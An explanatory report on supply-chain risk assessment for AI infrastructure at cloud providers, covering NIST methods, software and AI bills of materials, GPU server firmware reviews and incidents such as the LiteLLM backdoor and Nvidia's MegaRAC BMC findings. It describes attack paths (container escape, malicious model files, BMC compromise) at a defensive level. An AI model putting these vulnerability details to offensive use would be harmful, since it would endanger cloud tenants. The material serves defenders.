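# Supply-chain risk assessment for AI infrastructure at cloud providers

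## What cloud providers buy in to run AI, and what a supply-chain risk assessment does

A supply-chain risk assessment is a structured judgement of how a supplier or its product could harm a system, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Cloud providers need these assessments because they make only part of what they rent out. A customer that rents a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation, typically gets one firm's chip in another firm's server, running software written by thousands of people. The provider chose and combined these parts, and its customers will hold it responsible when a part fails.

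Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines the risk broadly to include harm from suppliers, their own suppliers, and the products and services they sell. The guidance is for US federal agencies, though any company may adopt the method. It has no chapter on AI.

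### The parties

The largest general cloud providers, such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs; Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* names CoreWeave, Lambda, Voltage Park and Crusoe as the leading examples. A tenant is a customer whose workload shares a provider's infrastructure with other customers. Chip vendors, server makers and software maintainers are upstream of the provider. A software maintainer may be a large company or a few volunteers with no contract with anyone. Auditors examine the provider's controls and write reports for its customers.

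These roles overlap. Neoclouds rent capacity to hyperscalers as well as to startups and research labs, according to the business site Verdict. The research firm ABI Research values one multi-year deal between the neocloud Nebius and Microsoft at $19 billion. Microsoft then has the same reasons to assess Nebius that Nebius has to assess its server makers. Nvidia, the main GPU vendor, both sells hardware to neoclouds and invests in them, so a neocloud may have to assess one of its own shareholders.

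Every cloud provider is also a supplier in its customers' risk assessments. Boyens and colleagues count cloud providers among the outside services that an agency should examine. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, lists what customers should request from whoever hosts their models: cryptographic proof that the infrastructure matches its declared configuration, vulnerability scans, access logs, records of where a model came from, and outside security assessments. A provider can supply much of this only if its own suppliers have given it the necessary information. For instance, it cannot prove that a server runs the right firmware if the server maker never told it how to identify that firmware.

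### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on rented GPUs, and a shopper types a question. The question first reaches a managed ML platform, a cloud service that trains, stores or runs models so that customers don't have to operate the machines. The provider usually builds the platform itself, using a good deal of open-source software. A gateway at the platform's entrance checks credentials and routes each request to a model, so a gateway failure can affect every request from every customer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how attackers in early 2026 published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library. The release stole cloud credentials and the keys to container clusters.

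The gateway passes the question to the serving software, which runs the model. Much of this software is open source; vLLM is a common choice. The serving software has already loaded the model file, which holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. That file may come from the tenant, the model's developer, or a public hub such as Hugging Face. A model with tampered weights gives its users misleading output. A malicious file can do more harm, because some file formats execute code on loading. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding them a year later. The serving software can also be insecure. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of an inference server that requires no login, which lets an outsider use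 expensive GPU time and copy or poison the models. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that where tenants share a store of cached answers, poor separation can expose one tenant's data to another.

The serving software is packaged in a container, which runs in isolation from other containers but shares the host's operating-system kernel, the core that controls memory, devices and processes. Container runtimes, which start containers and set their limits, are mostly open source, and the GPU vendor adds a component that lets a container use the GPU. A flaw in the runtime or the GPU component can allow a container escape, in which code inside one container acts on the host machine and therefore on every other container there.

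Programs send work to the GPU through a driver written by the GPU vendor. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel with the kernel's full privileges, so an attacker who exploits that part can take over the operating system. The operating system is normally Linux, either the provider's own build or one from a distributor such as Red Hat or Canonical. Some providers give each tenant a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which should confine the damage from a kernel flaw to that machine. Drivers can also cause problems without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an update that changes how a driver handles floating-point arithmetic can shift training results and model answers at the same time.

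Firmware is software stored on a device that runs below the operating system, starts the device and controls its hardware. A GPU server has firmware on its motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives. It also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets staff manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off. They use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system and update other firmware. The server comes from a firm such as Dell or Supermicro, or from a contract manufacturer that builds a hyperscaler's own design, but the BMC chip often comes from a specialist such as ASPEED and its firmware from yet another company. These two companies are sub-tier suppliers, meaning they supply the provider's supplier. Malicious code in a BMC can survive reinstallation of the operating system and still be there when the next tenant rents the machine. If the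 BMCs share a poorly divided management network, the code may spread to the rest of the fleet.

Then the GPU does the arithmetic. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and all four companies depend on outside factories. While the GPU works on the shopper's question, its memory holds both the question and the model's weights, so a compromised GPU exposes both. Smith and Ingram cite research on malicious circuits hidden in chips, and on an attack that recovers a whole model from the unencrypted traffic between processor and GPU. This attack needs physical access to the machine. The evidence for both threats is academic work from 2021, not an incident at a cloud provider.

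A large model rarely fits on one GPU, so its computation is split across many GPUs connected by network cards, cables and switches, which come from Nvidia or from firms such as Broadcom and Arista. A fault in this network can stall a whole cluster, and a compromised switch may expose any unencrypted data that passes through it.

The provider's responsibility for this stack depends on what the tenant rents. In what the Coalition for Secure AI calls self-hosting on cloud infrastructure, the provider looks after the servers, storage and physical network, while the tenant secures the operating system and everything above it. With a managed service, the provider is responsible for nearly all of the stack, and the tenant can see much less of it.

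The stack is also far too big for an assessment to cover every part in equal depth. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it draws in 11,508 software packages, totalling about 392 million lines of code. That count excludes BMCs, server firmware and chips. The next section discusses which parts deserve an assessment.

### Kinds of risk

The same broken component can have quite different causes, and the evidence an assessor looks for depends on the cause.

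- Deliberate tampering means that someone altered the product on purpose. Boyens and colleagues give the case of a chip supplier that hides a backdoor in the root of trust, the hardware component whose correct behaviour everyone assumes and from which checks on everything else start.
- A counterfeit is a part that is not what the seller claims, such as a used or relabelled chip. The seller may want only money, but the part can fail early or lack its security features.
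- An accidental vulnerability is an honest mistake in design or code that an attacker could later exploit.
- A breached supplier is itself a victim, and attackers use it to reach its customers. LiteLLM belongs here. Signatures offered little protection, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, because a compromised build system can put a valid signature on malicious code.
- Loss of supply covers bankruptcy, war, a factory fire or a decision to serve other buyers first. Boyens and colleagues describe a manufacturer that runs short of critical parts after a ransomware attack on a supplier three tiers down.
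- Legal restriction means that the product works but sanctions, procurement bans or export controls stop the provider from buying it or renting it to certain customers.

US procurement law uses a narrower definition than Boyens and colleagues, who include accidents and shortages. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 counts only risk from an adversary with the intent and capability to do harm. The wider definition suits a cloud provider better because a tenant without working GPUs has lost its service whether or not anyone intended it. However, it mixes judgments about an adversary's capability and intent with estimates for events such as floods and bankruptcies, which the assessor can base on how often they have happened.

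### What an assessment produces

An assessor gathers information on how the provider will use the product, what the supplier discloses, and what other sources reveal about both. In the sample method from Boyens and colleagues, the assessor then rates threat, vulnerability and impact, each from low to critical. The assessor combines the threat and vulnerability ratings into a likelihood, then combines likelihood with impact to get the overall exposure.

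A baseboard management controller (BMC) might have an exposed and reasonably exploitable firmware flaw, but come from a supplier that nobody appears to be targeting. Low threat and high vulnerability make compromise "moderately likely". If the BMC controls machines whose loss would cripple the business, the impact is critical and the overall exposure is high. The same BMC in an isolated test machine, where a failure would harm hardly anyone, has low exposure. The rating therefore applies to a product in a particular use, and a provider cannot simply copy it from one data centre to another.

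The ratings are fairly loose judgements. The sample text describes both a "high" and a "critical" threat as imminent, so two careful assessors could easily score the same supplier differently. The written reasons are probably more useful than the score. Boyens and colleagues want the record to include the findings, their sources, the assessor's confidence in them and the rationale for the decision, so that someone else can reconsider the decision later.

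The provider usually makes one of four decisions. It can accept the product as it is. It can accept the product with conditions, for example that the server maker signs its firmware and reports new flaws within a set number of days, or that the product stays out of machines that several tenants share. It can add its own safeguard, such as a separate network for the BMCs. Or it can reject the product and buy another. Boyens and colleagues use slightly different terms (accept, avoid, mitigate, share, transfer). Sharing or transferring risk generally means contract terms or insurance, which fit under conditions.

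They also caution that a warning sign, such as a supplier's foreign ownership, does not by itself make the risk unacceptable, and that a safeguard can replace one risk with a larger one. For example, a provider that adds a second server maker to protect its supply also has a second set of firmware to check. Legal bans, by contrast, do not involve weighing risks. A federal agency must exclude a supplier on a prohibited list, however good its product, unless an exception or waiver applies.

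### Why AI makes this harder

A cloud provider can realistically reject a supplier when several firms sell much the same thing, as they do with power supplies. This is mostly not the case for AI chips. Many tenants ask for Nvidia GPUs by name because they wrote their software for them, and a neocloud that rejected Nvidia would have little to rent out. The provider can still set conditions for the supplier and add safeguards, but setting conditions takes bargaining power, which a hyperscaler has and a small neocloud mostly lacks.

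The assessor can also see less of the code. Nvidia publishes source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver but ships GPU firmware in compiled form. A provider can check that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature, but it largely has to rely on Nvidia for assurance that the signed code is sound.

Renting a GPU brings a tenant closer to the kernel than renting most other hardware does. The tenant's own programs reach the chip through a large, privileged driver, so on a shared machine an ordinary driver bug may give the tenant access to other customers' work.

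Model weights can be the most valuable thing a tenant owns, and a thief who copies the file has the product. This should raise the threat rating for any component that handles weights in readable form, including parts that few people would have thought worth attacking in an ordinary web server. Weights are also hard to vouch for. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a matching checksum shows that nobody has changed the file, but not how its maker produced it.

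Finally, the hardware changes quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre GPU roughly every year, and Nebius alone offers H100, H200, L40S, B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 models, according to ABI Research. A provider can learn rather little about a GB200 system from an assessment of an H100 server, because the two have different firmware and different main processors. Boyens and colleagues warn that a supply-chain weakness can take years to be discovered. By then a provider may have bought two or three further generations from the same supplier.

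## Deciding which suppliers and components to assess

A provider that can't assess every supplier and component has to choose which to assess, and it should be able to explain that choice later. NIST SP 800-161, by Boyens and colleagues, describes a method for this. The provider lists its components and suppliers, identifies the most important components, traces their suppliers, decides how deeply to review each one, and records its decisions. It will probably need to repeat these steps, because a closer look at one component often shows that another matters more than expected.

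The current version is Revision 1, which NIST published in May 2022 and later updated with corrections dated 1 November 2024. The corrections clarify its advice on vulnerability reports and software lists and fix errors such as misnumbered controls. NIST still named Revision 1 as its guidance in its July *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Listing components and suppliers

The first list of suppliers and components usually comes from purchase orders, asset records and software scans. Boyens and colleagues suggest recording each item's manufacturer, model, serial number, firmware version and position in the rack. A provider that learns of a bad batch of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) can use the rack positions to find them.

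Purchase records list products but give little information about the parts inside. To identify those parts, the provider needs a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's parts. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets the current minimum for software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in July with 17 partner agencies. It has 17 fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. Eight describe each component and nine describe the list itself.

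| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Component name; component version | The product and the exact release |
| Component producer | The organisation that made it |
| Component identifiers | Standard codes for looking it up in vulnerability databases |
| Component hash value; hash algorithm | A fingerprint of the executable file, and the method that produced it |
| Component licence | The terms of use |
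| Component dependency relationship | Other components that it needs in order to run |
| SBOM author; author signature | Who wrote the list, with a signature that exposes later changes |
| SBOM version; timestamp | The edition of the list and its last change |
| Data format name; format version | How software should read the list |
| Tool name; tool version | The program that generated the list |
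| Generation context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the build |

The last field matters because a list made from source code can omit whatever the build process adds. CISA also now expects the list to include indirect dependencies (the components of components), not just the top-level components expected in the 2021 version.

The minimum contents of a hardware bill of materials are less settled. Such a bill typically gives the maker and part number of each chip and board. In their supplier questionnaire, Boyens and colleagues ask for a bill covering all "logic-bearing" parts, meaning anything that someone can read, write or program. This limit is useful for a GPU server because it includes the BMC chip and excludes the brackets.

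For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum in May, to be used on top of the ordinary software list. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

- *Metadata* describes the list itself, much as in an SBOM.
- *System* names the AI system, its producer and its components, and traces how data moves between them, including calls to outside services.
- *Models* is the largest cluster. It gives each model's name, version, producer and licence, a hash of its weights or model file, how its makers trained it, and any earlier model it derives from.
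- *Datasets* covers the origin, content, licence and sensitivity of the data.
- *Infrastructure* lists the software needed to run the system and links to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists.
- *Security* gives the controls in place, certifications and a link to known vulnerabilities.
- *Performance* covers measures such as robustness and uptime.

A cloud provider will notice that its own layer gets two elements out of 50.

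Neither document creates a legal duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require makers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but they keep this documentation for regulators and do not have to give it to customers. A provider that wants the SBOM should therefore ask for it in the contract.

### What the lists cannot show

CISA wants recipients of a software bill of materials (SBOM) to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the flawed component isn't listed. That works only when the list is complete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that CISA left checks on accuracy and completeness outside the document's scope. SBOM authors must mark what they don't know and what they are withholding, but they can't flag a component they never noticed. The provider can run its own analysis tool on the delivered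 file and compare the results with the list, which is worth the effort for at least the most important components.

Tampering is harder to catch with these lists. A list's signature and hashes reveal only changes made after the author created them, so every entry will still match if an attacker altered the code earlier. Signing and build records, which the section on open-source packages covers, address part of this problem. Similarly, a part number in a hardware list does not prove which chip is on the board, and the training history in an AI list is only the producer's own account.

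A component list is most useful when someone discloses a new flaw, because the provider can search its lists in minutes instead of asking every supplier. It cannot reveal flaws that nobody has found. Suppliers can also issue security advisories in a standard format, such as VEX, to tell customers whether a known flaw actually affects a product.

### A supplier outside the product

Some suppliers do not appear in any bill of materials because they contribute nothing to the product. In April 2026, an attacker used one such supplier to breach Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker first compromised Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one Vercel employee was using. Trend Micro traces the breach to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February, after which the attacker used stolen access tokens, which let an outside application act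 in a user's account without the password.

The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". These variables are settings that customers store for their programs, and they often include passwords and access keys. Vercel first identified a limited subset of customers as affected and later found a small number of further accounts. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that the attacker had not altered the software packages that Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

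Vercel describes Context.ai's product as a tool that an employee used and mentions no purchase by the company. An inventory built from contracts and invoices would probably have missed it, and so would a perfect SBOM for Vercel's platform. The NIST method is likely to miss such tools too. In the sample text from Boyens and colleagues, an assessment starts when someone who wants to introduce a product requests one, and an employee who connects an application to a work account in a few clicks is unlikely to do that.

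Administrators of office systems such as Google Workspace can list the outside applications that staff have connected, and Vercel urged them to check for this one. A cloud provider should add that list to its inventory, starting with staff who can reach production systems, and stop those staff from connecting new applications without approval.

### Finding the critical components

Boyens and colleagues suggest starting with what the business must do and working back to the components it needs to do it. An inference provider must answer tenants' requests and keep their data separate. The exercise should include protective functions, such as the service that checks signatures on software updates. Customers never see this service, but an attacker who controls it can install any software they choose.

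Their questionnaire has 17 questions about the product's role in the buyer's organisation, among them whether it has root access, performs an essential security function or connects to a platform that customers use. The assessor then gives one overall grade, from low to critical, "based on holistic consideration" of the answers. There is no formula. For a cloud provider, five criteria cover most of what matters:

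- **Shared tenants.** How many tenants would the same flaw expose? One broken switch affects a few racks, but a flaw in the switches' software affects every rack that uses it.
- **Reach.** Can a tenant's own code or requests touch the component directly?
- **Privilege.** What could an attacker do after taking it over?
- **Replacement.** How long would it take to switch to something else?
- **Evidence.** What can the provider find out about it?

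I would not let them all affect the grade in the same way.

The more evidence is missing about a component, the more work the assessment will take, but missing evidence doesn't make the component more dangerous. If a supplier is easy to replace, losing it does less harm, but replacing it does little after a theft because the attacker already has the data.

A hypothetical cluster has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each and serves 300 tenants, some through a managed platform and others in their own containers on shared machines.

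| Component | Tenants exposed to one flaw | Tenant reach | Privilege | Replacement | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | All | Indirect, through the host | Controls the whole server | Very hard; tied to the server | Signed file, no parts list | Critical |
| GPU driver | All | Direct | Kernel | No substitute for these GPUs | Partly public source | Critical |
| Gateway library | All platform users | Direct, through requests | Holds credentials | About a week | Public source, frequent releases | Critical |
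| Switch software | All | Only as network traffic | Can read or block unencrypted traffic | Months | Supplier's SBOM | High |
| Power supplies | Those on servers with a bad batch | None | None over data | Days, from several makers | Test certificates | Moderate |
| Charting library on a staff dashboard | None directly | None | Runs in staff browsers | Days | Public source | Low |

The gateway library is critical because of the credentials it holds, but a ranking by spending or difficulty of replacement would put it near the bottom, since it is free and takes a week to replace. The charting library's low grade should rise if staff can also restart servers from the dashboard that uses it, because malicious code in the library could then restart them too. Boyens and colleagues advise checking even low-impact systems for links to more important ones.

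### Why multiplied scores can mislead

Many organisations rank risks by grading impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Malicious BMC firmware with impact 5 and likelihood 2 would score 10, and rank below a bad batch of power supplies with impact 3 and likelihood 4, which would score 12. If the top impact grade were labelled 10 instead of 5, the firmware would score 20 and rank first, even though neither risk had changed.

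Multiplying the grades is a problem because they only give an order. Grade 5 is worse than grade 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, and multiplication depends on that. If each grade stood for a tenfold increase, adding the grades would be correct, and A and B would tie at 7.

If one risk is graded at least as high as another on both likelihood and impact, and higher on one of them, it scores higher whatever positive numbers the grades carry, as long as higher grades get higher numbers. The score is unreliable when one risk has the higher impact and the other the higher likelihood, because the ranking can then depend on the numbers chosen. Assessors typically face this second case, in which they must choose between a rare disaster and a common nuisance.

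An assessor can try to settle such cases by calculating expected losses in dollars. If malicious BMC firmware would cost $50 million and has a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the expected loss is $500,000. A bad batch that would cost $1 million and has a 20% chance has an expected loss of $200,000, so the firmware ranks first. But if the firmware's chance is 0.2%, its expected loss falls to $100,000 and the order reverses. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which percentage is right. Boyens and colleagues see clear advantages in quantitative methods for combining similar risks, but they warn against combining very different scenarios into one number that nobody can explain.

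Simple scores are defensible because they take little effort and make assessors consider the same two things every time, while the more exact alternative may rest on guesses. A provider with thousands of components also needs a quick way to sort them. Craft's *The Federal Practitioners Guide to Supply Chain Risk Due Diligence* (2026), a vendor's guide for US government buyers, accepts weighted scores for deciding what to assess first, but not as the final assessment. That seems right. A provider can use scores to sort components into broad groups, try a few different labels to see which components change group, and have a person review those.

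The sample table from Boyens and colleagues avoids the multiplication by assigning a result to each combination of likelihood and impact. An unlikely event with critical impact is rated "high", while a highly likely one with moderate impact is rated "moderate". Relabelling cannot change these results, and readers can see the trade-offs and dispute them. But half of the table's 16 combinations are rated high or critical, including every one with critical impact. A provider can therefore use the table to decide that BMC firmware needs a serious review, but not to rank its 50 most important components.

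### Tracing sub-tier suppliers

For components with a high or critical grade, the provider next examines the supplier's own suppliers. Boyens and colleagues recommend asking whether the supplier has identified its critical suppliers, can match part numbers to manufacturers, and has said where it will buy replacement parts. The last question is easy to forget, but it matters because a cluster that passed its checks on delivery may gradually fill with spare parts from other sources.

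The supply chain for BMC firmware includes the chip and firmware companies and also the open-source code inside the firmware. The provider normally has a contract only with the server maker, so it gets most of its information second-hand. It can check some of the server maker's answers against the firmware file.

Tracing can also show that two suppliers are less independent than they look. If both of a provider's server makers use the same BMC chip and firmware, one flaw could affect the whole fleet, and having a second server maker protects only against problems at the first. The provider will miss this if it assesses each supplier separately.

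A provider can reasonably stop tracing suppliers down the chain once the remaining parts hold no code, handle no secrets and are easy to buy elsewhere. If a supplier won't name the next company down, the provider should record that as a finding and decide whether it can accept not knowing.

### Setting the depth of review

Boyens and colleagues say the rigour of a review should reflect its priority, partly because suppliers can be overwhelmed with requests. They let each organisation decide how many levels to use. *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* by Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026) is a short guide for the lower levels. It covers foreign ownership or control, the product's origin, and the supplier's resilience, basic security practices and supply-chain tiers. NIST (2026) presents this as the minimum reasonable research on a potential supplier.

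In the invented cluster, the provider might only scan the charting library automatically for known flaws and do the minimum research on the power-supply makers. The switch maker would answer the full questionnaire. The provider would also need to conduct a technical examination of the three critical components. A questionnaire is little use for the gateway library, since its volunteer maintainers have no obligation to answer.

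Large providers publish little about how they tier their suppliers. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme, one of the more detailed public examples, sorts suppliers largely by the data they handle. Suppliers that process personal or confidential data confirm each year that they meet Microsoft's requirements, and Microsoft asks those with riskier work for an independent assessment. This approach suits a payroll service or a marketing agency, but not a supplier of BMC firmware, which may never receive any of the provider's data. Providers therefore need a separate ranking based on what each product can do.

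### Recording the decision

For a single system, the decision goes into a supply-chain risk management plan. *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans* announced NIST guidance that links this plan to the system's security and privacy plans. Boyens and colleagues also want each safeguard to have a named person responsible for it and a schedule for putting it in place. They allow emergency purchases to skip the normal process, and a provider short of GPUs may be tempted to use this exception. The record should show who approved the exception and when the missing assessment is due.

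The risk assessment record should also list the components that the provider decided not to assess, with the assumption behind each decision. For a dashboard's charting library, the entry might read "low risk, because the dashboard cannot control servers". An engineer who later adds a button to restart servers can then see that the grade no longer holds.

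## Reviewing GPU servers and firmware before accepting them

The provider starts examining a GPU server before buying it. Nobody can add a missing security feature to a finished chip, and a server maker that has already been paid has less reason to open its source code or promise years of updates. The provider therefore puts its most demanding requests into the purchase contract. It then reads whatever independent firmware reviews it can get and tests some of the servers when they arrive.

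### What to require in the contract

Features of the chip itself take the longest to get. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable state attackers, list what a contract for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) should specify:

- a built-in root of trust, with an identity that the factory puts into the chip
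- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that it can shut out the host machine whatever software the host is running
- encryption on the links between accelerators
- a check that only authorised code runs on the accelerator
- attestation, the device's signed statement of its identity and code
- protection against physical tampering

A chip vendor has to design in security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A buyer that wants to influence a chip must therefore request changes years before it can buy one. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Because Blackwell's design is already fixed, a provider ordering these servers can only record the weaknesses and add its own safeguards.

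A hyperscaler may develop a part itself, as Microsoft did with Hydra, a secure BMC announced in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. A neocloud mostly chooses from what is on sale, but since January 2026 it has been able to cite S.O.L.I.D., a public list of requirements for servers, accelerators, network cards and other devices. The list comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry community that shares data-centre designs.

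*Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) calls for firmware that the vendor signs and the device verifies before running it. Devices must reject older firmware versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. The provider must be able to erase all user data between tenants and to update or recover firmware remotely. Vendors must supply a software bill of materials with every production release and report vulnerabilities on a timeline agreed in advance with the buyer. *Requirements* sets no deadline for patches.

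A contract should say for how many years the vendor will patch each model, because a vendor may fix a flaw in some models and not others. This happened with a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from AMI that many hardware makers use. The flaw let attackers bypass the login, and NetApp (2025), which sells storage systems containing MegaRAC, scored its severity at 10 out of 10. On 15 May 2025 NetApp marked four of its hardware models "Won't Fix". On 25 June the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. The accompanying instruction, given in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, is to stop using the product if no mitigation is available. NetApp listed fixes for four other models on 30 July, but owners of the first four had no patch.

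It should also say how quickly the server maker will pass on other companies' fixes. In early September 2025, a bulletin from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, already listed Nvidia's fix for a flaw in the management interface of its ConnectX network cards. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026), which offers a fix for the same flaw in PowerEdge servers, came out nearly four months later at the earliest, though Dell may have shipped the fix for some models sooner. Hummel requires that customers be able to update a processor's microcode without involving any company but the processor vendor, because every extra company adds delay and might go out of business. A provider could reasonably ask for the same arrangement for GPUs and network cards.

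Source code is the hardest thing to get because vendors worry about competitors and leaks, and few will give it to every customer. Black Hat's *Lights Out* (2026) notes in its history of BMC research that MegaRAC source code leaked in 2021, after a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx. Attackers may therefore have had access to code that most server buyers could not read.

### How a S.A.F.E. review works

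OCP addresses the source-code problem by having one independent firm read the code and publish a summary for everyone. Microsoft and Google helped to launch this programme, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), in 2023. Bryankel (2023) explains in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, on Microsoft's Azure blog, that cloud providers had been hiring their own auditors to examine the same devices, and that the results usually stayed with the provider that commissioned them.

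A vendor or a customer can initiate a review, but the vendor always selects the reviewer from firms that OCP has approved. OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) includes some protections against lenient reviewers. New reviewers serve a year's probation, and OCP can remove one that endorses firmware with a hardcoded password. The vendor is not allowed to control its reviewer, but it is still the reviewer's client, which gives the reviewer some reason to be lenient.

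The reviewer begins with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong. It lists the security objectives, the likely attackers and their abilities, every interface they could reach, and the assets that need protection, such as secret keys. If the vendor has no threat model, the reviewer writes one. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), the vendor also supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The three work at NCC Group, a security firm that carries out these reviews.

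**Scope 1** covers code and architecture. The reviewer reads the source of the permanent start-up code and the updatable firmware, looking for built-in passwords, memory errors, leftover debugging access, outdated libraries and ways to bypass signature checks. They also describe sensitive functions, such as remote updates, so that buyers can decide which to restrict.

**Scope 2** includes all of Scope 1 and adds the boundaries between parts of the device. In one device, Kondziela and colleagues found that nobody had clearly defined how far the main system and a newly developed secure area should trust each other, so an attacker could use one to exploit the other. A reviewer who checks each part alone could easily miss this kind of flaw.

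**Scope 3** also tests resistance to physical attack. Testers may disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check, or look for secrets in its electrical emissions. Kondziela and colleagues recently needed only a short time to show that power disturbances could plausibly defeat a device's firmware checks at start-up. A processor may get a Scope 3 review for its root of trust and a Scope 2 review for everything else, so a buyer needs to know which review each part received.

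**Findings and retest.** The vendor gets a confidential report with every finding and suggested remedies. It decides which findings to fix, and the reviewer tests those fixes. Reviews can find many flaws even in careful designs. For example, NCC Group identified 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Caliptra team addressed them before publication.

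The reviewer then signs a short-form report, a machine-readable summary for the public. It gives the review's scope and a hash that identifies the exact firmware file, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a short description. The vendor may leave out findings that need a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewer may refuse to issue the report if the vendor withheld too much information for the reviewer to cover the agreed scope.

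The OCP Security Workgroup requires a review of every production version of the firmware. For each later version, the reviewer examines what changed and whether the changes affect the parts already reviewed. IOActive, one of the reviewers, expects these follow-ups to take 75–90% less code-review effort, according to its sales page, *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*. OCP will require AI-assisted review from 1 January 2027, which may make frequent reviews even more practical.

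A S.A.F.E. review does not produce a pass or fail result. A product earns the "OCP S.A.F.E. Approved" label when its vendor publishes the report, even if the report contains unfixed vulnerabilities. The marketing obscures this. For example, AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) uses the word "certification" and says that compliance ensures the product meets stringent requirements. A provider should therefore base its decision on the report's findings rather than the label.

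S.O.L.I.D. has since given reviewers specific requirements to check against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one firm's review service, explains that when a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. But IOActive puts missed requirements in the confidential long report, which the provider has to request from the vendor, probably under a non-disclosure agreement.

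The vendor also decides whether to publish anything. If there is no public report, the vendor may never have commissioned a review or may have disliked the result. Published reports therefore probably make firmware in general look better than it is. The provider can ask the vendor whether anyone has reviewed this version, and make the purchase conditional on seeing the report. Hummel goes further and requires publication, but accepts that a buyer may use a product with known vulnerabilities after weighing each one.

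### Which firmware has a public report

OCP keeps the short-form reports in a public repository, sorted by vendor, year and product. The reviews that vendors and reviewers have announced cover some parts of a GPU server better than others.

- **BMCs.** AMI (2025) points to a report from December 2024 on MegaRAC Community Edition, its open-source BMC firmware. The critical flaw in NetApp's hardware was in MegaRAC SPx, a different product.
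- **GPUs.** In October 2023 Bryankel named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short-form report, for its MI300X GPUs. A prototype from 2023 is little help to a provider that is about to install current firmware.
- **Network cards.** Many cards carry an option ROM, a small program that runs while the server starts. Microsoft signs these programs so that servers will accept them. Under *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements*, which kevintremblay first posted in 2021 and Microsoft updated in October 2025, vendors need a S.A.F.E. review of at least Scope 1 every 12 months, and another after any substantial code change. The rule covers only the code that Microsoft signs, which leaves out the firmware that handles network traffic, and it does not mention publication.
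- **Other parts.** Public reports also cover Caliptra, an SK hynix solid-state drive and AMI's open-source boot firmware for one generation of AMD servers.

A review report is useful only if the hash it lists matches the file that the provider will install. With BMCs, the hashes often differ because server makers adapt the firmware company's code to their own boards. According to a reviewer quoted by AMI, OCP now also allows source code to be reviewed before it is packaged as firmware. That helps server makers that build on the code, but it gives the cloud provider no finished file to compare. The server maker should therefore say which reviewed version it started from and commission a review of its own changes.

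### What Nvidia found in one BMC

The best-documented example of what a review can uncover is Nvidia's study of AMI's MegaRAC, a BMC firmware package commonly used in data-centre servers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the work, which Nvidia's offensive security team first presented at DEF CON in August 2023 as *Breaking BMC*.

The team had no source code, so it took the firmware image from a device, reverse-engineered the compiled program, and wrote attacks to find out which flaws mattered in practice. It found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. Some of the causes were old or elementary, and a buyer can ask about each one.

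| Cause | Consequence | What to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A login weakness public since 2013 | An outsider could work out usernames and passwords | Which old management protocols are on, and can we turn them off? |
| Encryption keys stored beside the encrypted passwords | The team recovered the whole user database | Where does the firmware keep its keys? |
| Powerful management functions, on by default | A logged-in user could read and change the BMC's memory | Which functions are on at delivery, and who needs them? |
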